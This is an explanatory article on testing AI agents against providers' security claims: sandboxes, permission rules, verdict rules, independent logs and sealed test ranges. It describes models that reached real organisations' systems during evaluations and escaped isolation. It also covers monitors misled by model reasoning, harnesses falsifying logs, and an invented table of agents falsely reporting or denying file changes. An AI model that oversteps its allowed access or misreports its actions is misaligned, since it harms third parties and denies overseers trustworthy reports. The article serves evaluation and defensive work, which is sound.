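# Testing AI services against their own security and safety claims

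## What is tested when a service is held to its own claims

Companies that sell AI services publish statements about how those services protect customers. A provider may write that code from the AI runs in a sealed-off environment, or that a filter stops dangerous answers. Claim-based testing checks each of these statements by experiment to see whether the service behaves as described. The method comes from the certification of security products. It is harder to apply to AI services because providers have documented few of their protections.

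In an invented example, a company sells a coding agent, a language model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. Its tools read files, edit them and run programs. The company writes in its manual that the agent cannot change files outside the project folder. This is a claim, meaning a provider's statement that its service prevents, limits or records something. To test it, an evaluator places a harmless file in a neighbouring folder and gives the agent forty ordinary programming tasks. Testers call such a file a canary, because its appearance or alteration in the wrong place proves that something crossed a boundary. After each task, a script compares the file with a saved copy. The script is the oracle, the procedure used to decide whether a run violated the claim.

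A company claims that a restriction in its service prevents any change to a file, but the file changes in three of an evaluator's forty runs. The evaluator then repeats the tasks with the restriction switched off, and the file changes in twenty-six runs, which shows that the test can detect a failure. The gap is the difference between the protection the company claimed and the protection the evaluator observed in the same version and configuration.

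Every test rests on a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can do and what needs protection. In this example there was no attacker, and the evaluator was concerned only with protecting the rest of the disk from a careless agent. The same claim would need a harder test if the threat model included a hostile outsider who can influence what the agent reads.

Real providers make claims like this one. In October 2025, *How we approach security*, a page by the AI developer Anthropic about its coding agent Claude Code, said that write operations are "strictly confined to the project scope".

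### Where the protection sits

Software enforces some protections, but those that come from training and the system prompt hold only as far as the model complies. A developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and that training carries over to every product that uses the model. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's messages, adds rules for one product. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, point out that training makes an unsafe action less likely but cannot rule it out, because language models are probabilistic. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit body for software security, advises in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* against treating the system prompt as a secret or using it as a security control.

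The harness is the software around the model that runs its tools, applies permissions and keeps logs. When the model outputs a request to delete a file, the file is unaffected until the harness carries out the request, so the harness is a natural place to stop it. A permission rule is a setting that allows a kind of action, forbids it or sends it to a person for approval. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Anthropic also states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the rules, and that instructions in a prompt influence what the model attempts but don't change what Claude Code permits.

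A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and networks the code inside it can reach. It often works a layer below the harness. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code checks permission rules in its own process before a tool runs, while the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the sandbox's file limits on shell commands and any programs they start. Those limits do not apply to the agent's built-in tool for reading files. Users can widen the sandbox's read access, but they cannot undo a deny rule in the centrally managed settings. To test whether an agent can read a certain folder, an evaluator therefore has to know which mechanism guards it and who may have changed the settings. Lecture slides from UT Austin summarize the design as two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask.

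Content filters, which classify inputs or outputs and block those in forbidden categories, belong partly to each group. Software does the blocking, and the main model cannot prevent it. But another trained model often does the classifying, and it makes mistakes, so Hong and colleagues count these filters among the protections that reduce risk without a guarantee.

Logs prevent nothing. They support claims about recording, and an evaluator can test those by causing a known action and looking for the entry.

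A provider that says its service "cannot" do something is overclaiming if this depends on the model's compliance, because neither training nor a prompt can guarantee that. Hong and colleagues found an example in τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. An airline agent can cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken, because the rule against it is in the prompt and no code checks it. In their experiments, enforcing such rules in code eliminated a large class of violations. Software enforcement can also fail, through bugs, wrong settings or a route that the check does not cover. But those failures tend to repeat under the same conditions, while a model's compliance can vary from one run to the next.

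### Three questions that testers confuse

Security testers who try to make the service misbehave look for any harmful failure, including those the provider never mentioned. They often use adaptive testing, in which they design their attempts around the particular defence and revise those that fail.

In a general benchmark, the tester runs a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule and can compare one service with another. The benchmark's designers decided what counts as a failure, and they may never have seen the provider's documentation.

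Testing a service against its own claims checks whether it behaves as documented. This is the only kind of test in which the provider's own statement is the standard. The tester may borrow attacks from security testing and tasks from a benchmark, but has to judge the outcome against that statement.

Confusing these questions causes practical problems. SC Media, a cybersecurity trade publication, gives the example of an agent for searching internal documents that passed a vulnerability scan but still returned classified files to unauthorised users. The scan had covered malicious code and leaked credentials, but nobody had tested whether the retrieval system enforced each user's access rights. As SC Media notes, the same hostile queries could have been used for both a vulnerability test and a test of controls. The first records which attacks worked, while the second provides evidence of whether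 a particular boundary held.

The opposite mistake is to treat every weakness as a broken promise. Anthropic stated that Claude Code can write only within the project, and on the same page it stated that the agent can read files outside the working directory, which is useful for reaching system libraries. If an agent reads a private file elsewhere on the disk, that may be serious, especially if the contents then leave the machine, and an evaluator who sees it should report it. But it is not a gap between the provider's claims and the service's behavior, because the provider had openly said such reads were possible.

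To some extent, this definition rewards providers for promising little. The people who certify security products have had to deal with the same problem.

### Security targets in Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The central document in an evaluation is the security target, which Common Criteria (2022) defines as an "implementation-dependent statement of security requirements" for a target of evaluation. The target of evaluation is whatever combination of software, hardware and guidance the evaluators examine. The latest edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), still has a full clause on security targets.

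A security target first describes the assets, the threats to them, any policies the product has to enforce, and the assumptions about its surroundings. It then divides the security objectives between the product and the environment where the customer will run it. Evaluators check whether the product meets its objectives but assume that the environment meets the rest, so a product may pass on the assumption that, for example, it will run behind a firewall.

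The evaluators first examine the security target to judge whether the controls would counter the threats if they worked as described, which the standard calls sufficiency. They then test the product against the security target to learn whether the controls do work as described, which the standard calls correctness. The developer and evaluator use the security target beforehand to agree on what the evaluation will cover, and a buyer can read it afterwards to see what the evaluation covered.

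In the Claude Code example, a write outside the project folder would be a failure of correctness, and so a gap. The permitted reads raise a question of sufficiency, because the control may work exactly as the provider described and still be too weak for a customer with private files on the same disk.

The standard also partly answers the objection about narrow promises. Developers may submit only part of a product for evaluation, but Common Criteria does not allow them to present the result as an evaluation of the whole. They also may not describe the type of product misleadingly, such as by calling something a "firewall" when it works securely only if everyone who can connect through it is benign. If someone finds a new vulnerability after certification, the developer may repair the product or redraw the security target to exclude the weakness. Either change may invalidate the old result,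 and keeping the assurance requires a re-evaluation. Developers can still make narrow claims, but these rules make the narrowness visible to buyers who read the security target.

An AI service seldom comes with such a document. Its claims are spread across manuals, security pages and system cards (developers' reports on the testing of their models and products), none of which were written as test specifications. The evaluator has to assemble a substitute from these claims, rewording each so that some observation could refute it. Some claims cannot be reworded this way. A Common Criteria evaluation ends in a pass or a fail, but tests of claims about AI services need a third verdict. A claim is supported if the evidence establishes it, contradicted if the evidence refutes it, and undecidable if the evidence cannot settle it.

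### How little there is to test against

For many prominent agents, the evaluator will find almost no published claims to reword as tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers disclose about 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates. All 30 were publicly available, worked with considerable autonomy on general tasks, and had either many users or a prominent developer. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a browser or computer interface, and thirteen automated business processes. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public material such as documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but they commented substantively on only 4 of the 30 agents. The researchers ran no experiments on the agents' behaviour.

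Staufer and colleagues found documentation of sandboxing or a similar form of isolation for 9 of the 30 agents, mostly developer tools and browser agents. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Across the eight fields on safety, evaluation and impact, 135 of 240 entries were empty, with the highest rate (66%) among the business agents. Even a filled field may give an evaluator little information. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, reports that an outside firm performed penetration testing on its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no account of the method or results, so a reader cannot tell which protection the test covered.

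These figures count documents, and missing documentation does not prove missing protection. The index separates "None found" from "None", which means confirmed absence. Some of the other 21 agents may well run in sandboxes that their developers have not described publicly, and companies may hold internal evaluations that they do not release. The index also describes the situation only on 31 December 2025, leaves out specialised agents, and may miss documentation in languages other than English and Mandarin. Still, an undescribed sandbox is of little use for claim-based testing, because an evaluator can probe it but has no statement from the provider to compare with the result.

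Most benchmarks do not fill this gap with clear requirements of their own. Hong and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 that propose security or safety benchmarks for tool-using agents, and found 553. Filtering out robotics and reinforcement learning papers left 413. A language model, whose labels had agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 100, then removed 112 that did not propose a benchmark. The researchers reviewed the remaining 301 by hand and kept 80.

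They then asked whether each benchmark states requirements that someone could verify from the agent's actions. Forty-nine state no requirement. Another 19 state only a goal and leave the key word undefined, as in an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe". Together these are the 85% without a verifiable requirement. Seven benchmarks give verifiable rules, such as one that an airline agent may not help cancel a trip once the passenger has flown any part of it. The remaining five were too unclear to classify.

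When a benchmark's requirements are unstated, contradictions between its tasks can go unnoticed. Researchers found one when they tried to reconstruct the missing rules from test data in CRMArenaPro, a benchmark for agents in customer-management software. In one task, the agent should refuse to say whether a sales lead is qualified, because the benchmark treats the question as a breach of privacy. Another task expects an answer to a nearly identical question, so no single rule fits both. A score from such tasks cannot show whether a provider's agent respects privacy in the sense the provider meant.

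All five benchmarks whose verifiable rules apply across tasks concern specialised agents, such as airline service desks and in-car assistants. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the agents' limited tasks and tools, which let an author list the rules in advance. Providers of narrow services will probably also find it easier to write claims that an evaluator can test. The review relied on judgement to separate vague rules from verifiable ones, and its search may have missed papers, although a further check of 61 candidates found no more benchmarks with verifiable rules that apply across tasks. Benchmarks also reflect researchers' interests, and a company may hold its own agent to much stricter rules that it has never published.

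## Turning a written claim into a test with a fixed verdict rule

Before running any tests, an evaluator collects what the provider has written about the protection. Providers describe behaviour and default settings in product documentation, report measured rates in system cards, and tend to put their broadest promises on security pages. Contracts make some of those promises binding, and changelogs show when the protection changed. The evaluator also records the settings screen, because it shows which of the documented configurations they are running.

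### Dated copies

Each claim needs a saved copy marked with the date and product version, because providers often rewrite the pages where their claims appear. On 8 June 2026, Anthropic still stated, without naming any mode, that Claude Code could write only inside the project folder, and called this a "clear security boundary". By 24 August, Anthropic had dropped that phrase and limited the claim to Manual mode, in which the user approves the agent's actions. Between those dates, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several paid plans would start in auto mode, where a classifier model reviews actions in place of the user.

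An evaluator who tested in September against the June wording would accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise it no longer made, and one who tested in June without saving the wording could not prove that the promise had existed. In August, Anthropic also narrowed its open permission to read files outside the project, writing that in Manual mode Claude Code asks before its built-in tools read them. Reading such a file without asking would now count as a gap in Manual mode, but still not in auto mode.

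Settings can also change in the middle of a test. The code editor Cursor has a built-in agent, and the user's choice of run mode determines when the agent has to ask for approval. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Run mode not respected*, apparently from the company, explains that clicking Run in an approval prompt with a certain box ticked switches the user to a different run mode. An evaluator should therefore capture the settings screen before and after each batch of runs.

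### Disclaimers

Providers also write down what they do not promise. An evaluator should copy these disclaimers as carefully as the claims, because they help separate gaps from other weaknesses.

Cursor offers an allowlist of commands that the agent may run without asking. In October 2025, Cursor wrote in *Agent Security* that it did not consider the allowlist "a security control". In May 2026, it called the allowlist "not a security guarantee". By September, it had extended the disclaimer to all its run modes, including Auto-review, in which a classifier checks the riskier commands. It described the modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

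GitHub says the firewall around its Copilot cloud agent covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool. It does not cover set-up steps or servers that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents outside tools. GitHub adds that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall, which "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution".

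The developers of OpenClaw, software for running a personal assistant agent, go further. They state that it is "not a hostile multi-tenant security boundary", meaning that people who distrust each other should not share one installation. By default the agent runs commands on the host machine without approval prompts, which the developers call intentional. They also list the kinds of report they usually close without action, including reports of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text the agent reads) that does not bypass a policy, login or sandbox.

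Lists like that save work for both sides. Before their study of coding agents, researchers at the security firm NCC Group found it hard to tell which attacks a vendor would consider "by design" and which would cross a real boundary.

A disclaimer rarely removes every claim. GitHub still states that the firewall limits Copilot's internet access by default. It also states that a blocked request leads to a warning on the pull request (the page where developers review proposed changes), and that the warning shows the address and the command. A sophisticated bypass would not contradict these statements, but an ordinary shell command that reaches a host outside the allowed list would, and so would a blocked request that leaves no warning.

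### Sorting claims by what would refute them

A test has to be able to produce the observation that would refute the claim, and that observation differs from claim to claim. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The agent has no access to outside networks | One connection |
| Rate | The filter blocks 99% of harmful requests | A measured rate clearly below 99% on the same kind of requests |
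| Conditional on configuration | With the sandbox on, commands cannot write outside the project | One such write while the sandbox is on |
| Procedural | A person approves every command | One command that ran without approval |
| Too vague to test | The service is secure by design | No possible observation |

Before testing an absolute claim, an evaluator has to decide exactly what would violate it. Cursor writes that agents "cannot make arbitrary network requests with default settings". An evaluator could set up a server and watch for requests from the agent, but first has to define "arbitrary". Cursor's *Run Modes* lists dozens of hosts that sandboxed commands may reach by default, including package registries and github.com, so a request to one of those would not disprove the claim. The evaluator might count only requests to hosts that aren't on the list. Commands that need full network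 access go to the Auto-review classifier, which Cursor says can make mistakes, so the evaluator also has to decide whether a request the classifier let through violates the claim.

A rate applies only to the kind of cases it was measured on. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, 937 of 1,053. The commands came from a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted command in a permission prompt; the testers refused 143. In separate work with synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate of auto mode's classifier fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warned against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. An evaluator who uses a different set of commands measures a different rate, so a worse result would not refute either figure.

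To test the claim "blocks 99% of harmful requests", an evaluator has to specify the set of requests and the threshold. The evaluator might restate the claim as "version 4.1, with default settings, blocks at least 1,980 of the 2,000 requests in a fixed set". If the service fails to block 21 or more, the claim about that set is false. Testing a claim about harmful requests in general also requires a statistical margin, which depends on the number of runs.

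For a conditional claim, the evaluator must confirm that the condition held in every run. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and, according to Anthropic, is off by default. A write outside the permitted folders therefore refutes the sandbox claim only if a shell command made it while the sandbox was on. Customers can easily misjudge what one setting does. In *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, Microsoft warns VS Code users that turning on sandboxing does not block outbound network access by default. If the claim concerns default settings, the evaluator should use a fresh installation with no settings carried over from earlier use.

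In a procedural claim, a provider promises that a step takes place, often without defining the step. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it required approval before running shell commands, and that users could approve an action once or allow it automatically from then on. Before the test, the evaluator has to decide in writing, preferably with the provider's agreement, whether a permission given last week counts as approval of today's command.

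Nothing could refute Anthropic's statement that Claude Code is "built with security at its core". An evaluator can ask the company what the phrase means in practice, or look for a more specific claim elsewhere in the documents. If nothing more specific turns up, the evaluator lists the claim as untestable. The evaluator should not invent a strict reading and then announce that the provider failed it.

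### When two documents disagree

In the September 2026 copy of *Agent Security*, Cursor states that terminal commands need the user's approval by default. But according to the changelog in *Run Modes*, Cursor released Auto-review as the "recommended default" on 29 May. In that mode, allowlisted commands run immediately, other commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews the rest. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a third-party log of changes to the documentation, shows that by 23 June Cursor had revised several pages, including *Agent Security*, to present Auto-review as the default. The revision apparently left the statement about approval in place. *Run Modes* also gives two accounts of what happens to commands that cannot use the sandbox. In one passage the classifier reviews them, and in another Cursor asks for the user's approval.

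An evaluator who finds such a conflict first looks for a condition that would make both statements true. For example, a recommended default may differ from the setting on an older installation. The provider may be able to say which statement applies, and a contract sometimes specifies which document prevails. If the conflict remains, the evaluator should treat the statements as two claims and test both on a fresh installation of the same version. Testing only the statement that is easier to refute would exaggerate the fault, and automatically preferring the newer page would hide it. Suppose the agent runs thirty ordinary terminal commands and eleven of them produce no prompt. That result contradicts *Agent Security* and is consistent with *Run Modes*. The evaluator reports both verdicts and the disagreement between the pages, because a customer may have read only the security page.

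Documentation can also differ from the product's settings screen. In *Permissions.json allowlists disable Auto-review (with Sandbox)*, a user of Cursor 3.11.19 reported that an allowlist in a settings file made Auto-review impossible to select, although the public documentation showed the two working together. If this single report is right, an evaluator who followed the documentation on that version would have tested the wrong mode.

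### Fixing the verdict rule

Once the evaluator knows what kind of claim it is and which version of the text applies, the remaining step is to fix what will count as an answer. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes a definition. A claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies four things:

1. the policy and its version;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
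3. the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
4. the decision rule.

All four come before any verdict, because an auditor who has already seen the records could adjust the period or the wording to get the result they want. Zhao adapted the definition from professional assurance work, in which practitioners considering an engagement first ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet the definition, and an auditor can tell this without reading any logs.

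For a claim that every action meets a policy, Zhao's decision rule has three outcomes. The claim is contradicted when the required records show that an action within its scope violated the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record where it should appear must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. The provider then knows what to fix, which it would not if the claim were too vague to test.

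### "A person approves every external email"

Zhao illustrates the rule with an invented firm and constructed records. The firm's agent reads one folder of documents, summarizes them and sends documents by email. The firm states that a person approves every external email, but the statement does not specify a policy version, period, record or writer. Zhao rewrites it as the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7.

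Under P-7, each of these emails must fall within a grant. A grant is a permission from the firm's authorization server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count.

An auditor could settle the claim with three logs. The agent writes one, and the authorization server writes another, which lists grants. The third comes from the mail gateway, which handles every external email and computes the hash of each attachment it delivers. If the gateway's log is complete for March, the auditor can use it to check that no email is missing from the agent's log.

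The new claim is narrower than the old one in that it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient in a single step. It is also stricter, because clicking "confirm" in a chat window is not a grant, though it might well count as approval in ordinary English. A firm could fairly complain if an auditor added that requirement after reading the logs. Zhao advises auditors to agree on the decision rule with the operator first.

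Zhao then takes the claim through five states of evidence.

In State A the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and an email tool with no limit on the recipient's domain. This shows that the agent could email anyone, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The configuration doesn't record which emails the agent sent, so the March claim is undecidable.

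In State B, the auditor has all three logs for one email of 4 March. The agent's log lists a grant. The server's log shows that a user approved this grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and hash, and the gateway's log shows a delivery at 10:02:15 with a matching hash, so the email met the policy. The March claim is still undecidable, because the auditor would have to match every other delivery in the same way to support it.

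In State C, the agent sent an attachment to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface under the user's account, but the confirmation doesn't refer to a grant. The gateway's log confirms the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period in which the server could have issued a grant, and it contains no grant covering this email. The email therefore violated P-7, which contradicts the March claim. The verdict shows only that nobody gave the approval that the policy requires, and the user may still have wanted to send the email.

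In State D, the agent's entry for another email lists no grant and lacks the identifier that links entries across the logs. The server's log for that hour disappeared during a storage migration. There may never have been a grant, or its record may have been lost with the log, so the verdict for this email is undecidable. Zhao counts reporting a violation here as an error. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

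In State E, the agent's log passes every integrity check. It is signed and has a hash chain, where each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it does not log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email, but if a person sent it, the claim does not cover it. The email's verdict is therefore undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it.

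The email of 6 March is enough on its own to contradict the claim for the month as a whole. Without that email, the claim would be undecidable, no matter how many of the others complied.

### Why one exception can refute a claim that a full log cannot support

Part of this imbalance is ordinary logic, since one exception disproves any statement about "every" email. The rest depends on who writes the records.

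Zhao's proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In the first, the agent sends two emails with valid grants and logs both. In the second, it also sends a third email without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, but the agent's log is identical in both. A rule that reads only this log must therefore return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that never gives a false verdict must return "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because they verify in both histories.

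An auditor can tell the two histories apart with an independent gateway log, because the third email appears in it. The gateway entry proves only that the email went out, so the auditor also needs the complete list of grants to show that nobody approved it. With both records, this one unapproved email is enough to contradict the claim, even if other logs are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs records outside the audited party's control that would have revealed any violating email. The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the agent records that a person approved an email, the records could be the same even if nobody did.

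The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that the gateway and the server accurately record what passes through them. Zhao notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, even a perfect gateway log does not record emails that leave by another route.

Evaluators who run their own tests can often create the second record. A canary file and a saved copy of it serve as one, because the agent writes neither the copy nor the comparison. This is harder when the service runs on the provider's machines. Anthropic states that it logs all operations in Claude Code's cloud sessions. An evaluator with access to the log could perform twenty known operations and check that each was recorded. One missing entry would refute the claim, but finding all twenty would support it only for those operations. Zhao's example avoids another difficulty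 because it covers one finished month. A provider who writes that an agent "cannot" do something is also making a claim about future runs.

### What happens when a harness falsifies its own log

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tried this with real coding agents. They added a hash chain to the log of one harness, aider, and made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it omitted a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's hash chain verified in all 28 runs, while a log the researchers kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

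Every harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so the researchers build the outside log by recording each request to the model, each reply, each process the harness starts and each file it changes. They then compare this log with the harness's own. Entries that appear only in the outside log are omissions by the harness, and entries that appear only in the harness's log are inventions or alterations.

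These 28 runs were the study's easiest test, because the researchers knew beforehand what was false. For a stricter test, they fixed the comparison rules before producing any logs, then ran three harnesses 84 times with a model from another company. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs.

It also exposed omissions that nobody had planted. In 19 of its 28 runs in this set, SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran as released, left out tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent accepts one call per turn. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, so a log can be incomplete even when the provider is honest.

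Reading a log closely is a poor substitute for having a second log. In a test with 115 carefully altered logs, the model that best distinguished altered logs from originals flagged 49% of the altered ones and 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. Dai and colleagues also found that none of 16 agent frameworks had a log that outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it. That result is less certain because it relies on language models reading source code, and the human reviewers' sample did not include this property.

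Hash chains still help detect changes made after events are logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) reports a test of edits, deletions and swaps at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. The chain alone exposed every swap, and it exposed edits and deletions everywhere except at the last event, which has no successor to reveal the break. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system, notes that a party controlling both the log and the program that verifies it can rewrite the log from any point and recompute the chain. That party can also cut the log short, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Detecting either change requires an outside party to hold a copy of the latest hash. Even with that copy, a chain protects only the events that were logged.

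The outside log can also miss changes to results. Dai and colleagues set up 14 further runs so that any failing test result would be changed to a passing one before it reached the model or the harness's log. The record of model traffic then contained the false result too. The record of processes exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter, because it held the exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure. But it would not have revealed a change to the wording of an output. The study covers five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so it does not show how well the comparison works over days of use.

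### Claims that records cannot settle

Zhao did not test the method, and the email case includes no measurements. Zhao outlines a suitable test, which involves planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some fields or whole logs, then counting the correct verdicts and false contradictions and measuring the time per check. Until someone runs this test, it is unclear how often two auditors with the same claim and logs would agree.

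Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 at the earliest. But as Zhao points out, the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

Even perfect records can't verify some claims. A grant shows that someone approved a recipient and a file, but not that the person opened or understood the file. An approval log therefore can't establish "human oversight" if the provider means that people make informed decisions. Rules about what an email says pose a different problem, because the log fields show only where the email went and which file it carried. To check that an email "discloses no identifying information", a person or a classifier has to read and judge the text, and the evaluator needs to know how often those judgments are wrong.

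## Building a test that can detect a failure and stays contained

Once the claim and the verdict rule are in writing, the evaluator can build the test. A badly built test may appear to show that a protection held when nothing reached it. It may also harm outsiders, as happened to several organisations in 2026.

### Setting up

The evaluator first needs permission, either in a written agreement with the provider or in a published testing policy that covers the product and the kind of test planned. The permission should specify which accounts and systems the evaluator may test, whether they may switch protections off, and what to do if they reach someone else's data by accident. A provider can promise not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith, but that promise does not bind the cloud host, the email service or anyone else the agent can reach.

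For this reason the evaluator uses accounts opened for the test and fills them with planted data. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, studied whether agents that search the web pass on bad information from unreliable sites. Pushing a fake site up the real search rankings could have harmed ordinary users, so the researchers inserted one invented page into each agent's search results. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, connected a trading agent to a simulated trading backend and an email agent to an emulated Gmail. They acknowledge that such substitutes may lack restrictions that exist in the deployed system. If the provider's claim concerns one of those restrictions, the evaluator has to test the real service.

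Next, the evaluator keeps the versions of the agent, the model, the tools and the operating system fixed. This may be impossible on a hosted service, because the provider can update it without notice. In that case, alternating runs with the protection on and off helps, so that an update halfway through affects both sets. Web content can also change between runs, so Dong and colleagues saved search results and reused them across agents to keep those changes from affecting the scores.

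The evaluator tests the documented default configuration and any stricter one the claim names, and reports the results separately. The default results show what customers get if they never change the settings.

Each run starts from the same clean snapshot, a saved copy of the disk, the accounts and anything the agent remembers between sessions. Otherwise a file left over from one run can affect the next. The evaluator also has to separate their own preparations from the agent's actions. In a banking scenario, Zhou and colleagues plant the attacker's material before recording the baseline list of transactions, so that nothing from the set-up counts against the agent.

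The stopping rule comes last. It sets the number and length of the runs, because an evaluator who could stop at any time might stop when the result looks convenient. A test of an absolute claim can end at the first verified violation, but a test of a claim about a rate needs every planned run. The rule also lists events that end the test immediately, such as contact with a machine outside the test.

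### Checking that the test range is sealed

The test range is the set of machines and accounts where the test takes place. The claim that the range is isolated usually comes from whoever built it, and the evaluator should test that claim before any other.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what can happen when a test is not contained. Anthropic had given its Claude models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner Irregular, and neither company knew about it. Three models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic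 found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic concluded that carefully checking every access path beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner. The affected runs were hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts of a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it reported in a later assessment. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, all in exercises built by the same partner.

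An evaluator can do a basic check that the range is sealed using only a server they own outside it. The evaluator first confirms from outside the range that the server answers, because a server that was switched off would make the range look sealed. They then try to reach the server from every machine inside the range, including the practice machines that the agent is supposed to enter, and check the server's log to see whether any of those requests arrived.

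Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the only outside connection should be to the model's own interface, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Checking the configuration is not always enough. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic therefore also asks testers to let the model try to escape before the evaluation starts, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should instruct the model to stop and report if it succeeds. During the evaluation, a monitor given the permitted scope should alert a person and end any run that goes outside it.

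Some evaluations need internet access, which makes that monitor more important. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave one of the same models, Claude Mythos 5, internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

Anthropic also advises testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If the description is wrong, the model has a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. But an agent that obeys the instruction never tries to connect, so the evaluator can't tell whether a network restriction would have stopped it. The evaluator can solve this by naming their own server as the one outside address the agent may try to reach.

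These practices do not apply to customers using models with the normal safeguards, and Anthropic states that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in the July incidents. Testing a coding agent's file permissions carries a much smaller risk. But the evaluator will sometimes switch off a protection on purpose, so the test needs a second layer of containment outside the product's own sandbox.

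### What the agent says and what the monitor records

In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. The models had written this in their reasoning. In its later assessment, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on its statements. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model's actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

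An agent's report of its own actions is similarly weak evidence. The report may describe a refusal when the command has already run, or a finished job when the job failed. File changes, network traffic and process launches are better evidence, as long as something other than the agent records them.

Feng, Lin and colleagues built this preference into VERA, a framework for testing agents automatically (*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, 2026). Each test has a program that decides whether a violation occurred. Where possible, the program inspects the final state of the environment, such as a changed repository or a sent payment. If the final state doesn't show whether a violation occurred, the program uses the record of tool calls, which is weaker evidence because a call may have had no effect. It relies on the agent's reply only when the reply itself is the violation, for example when it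 contains a password.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. An evaluator again tests a company's claim that its coding agent cannot change files outside the project folder. This time, the evaluator explicitly asks the agent to add a line to the canary file in each of 60 runs.

| | The file changed | The file did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent says it added the line** | 4 runs: a violation, truthfully reported | 9 runs: no violation, but a false report of success |
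| **The agent says it did not add the line** | 3 runs: a violation, with a false denial | 44 runs: no violation |

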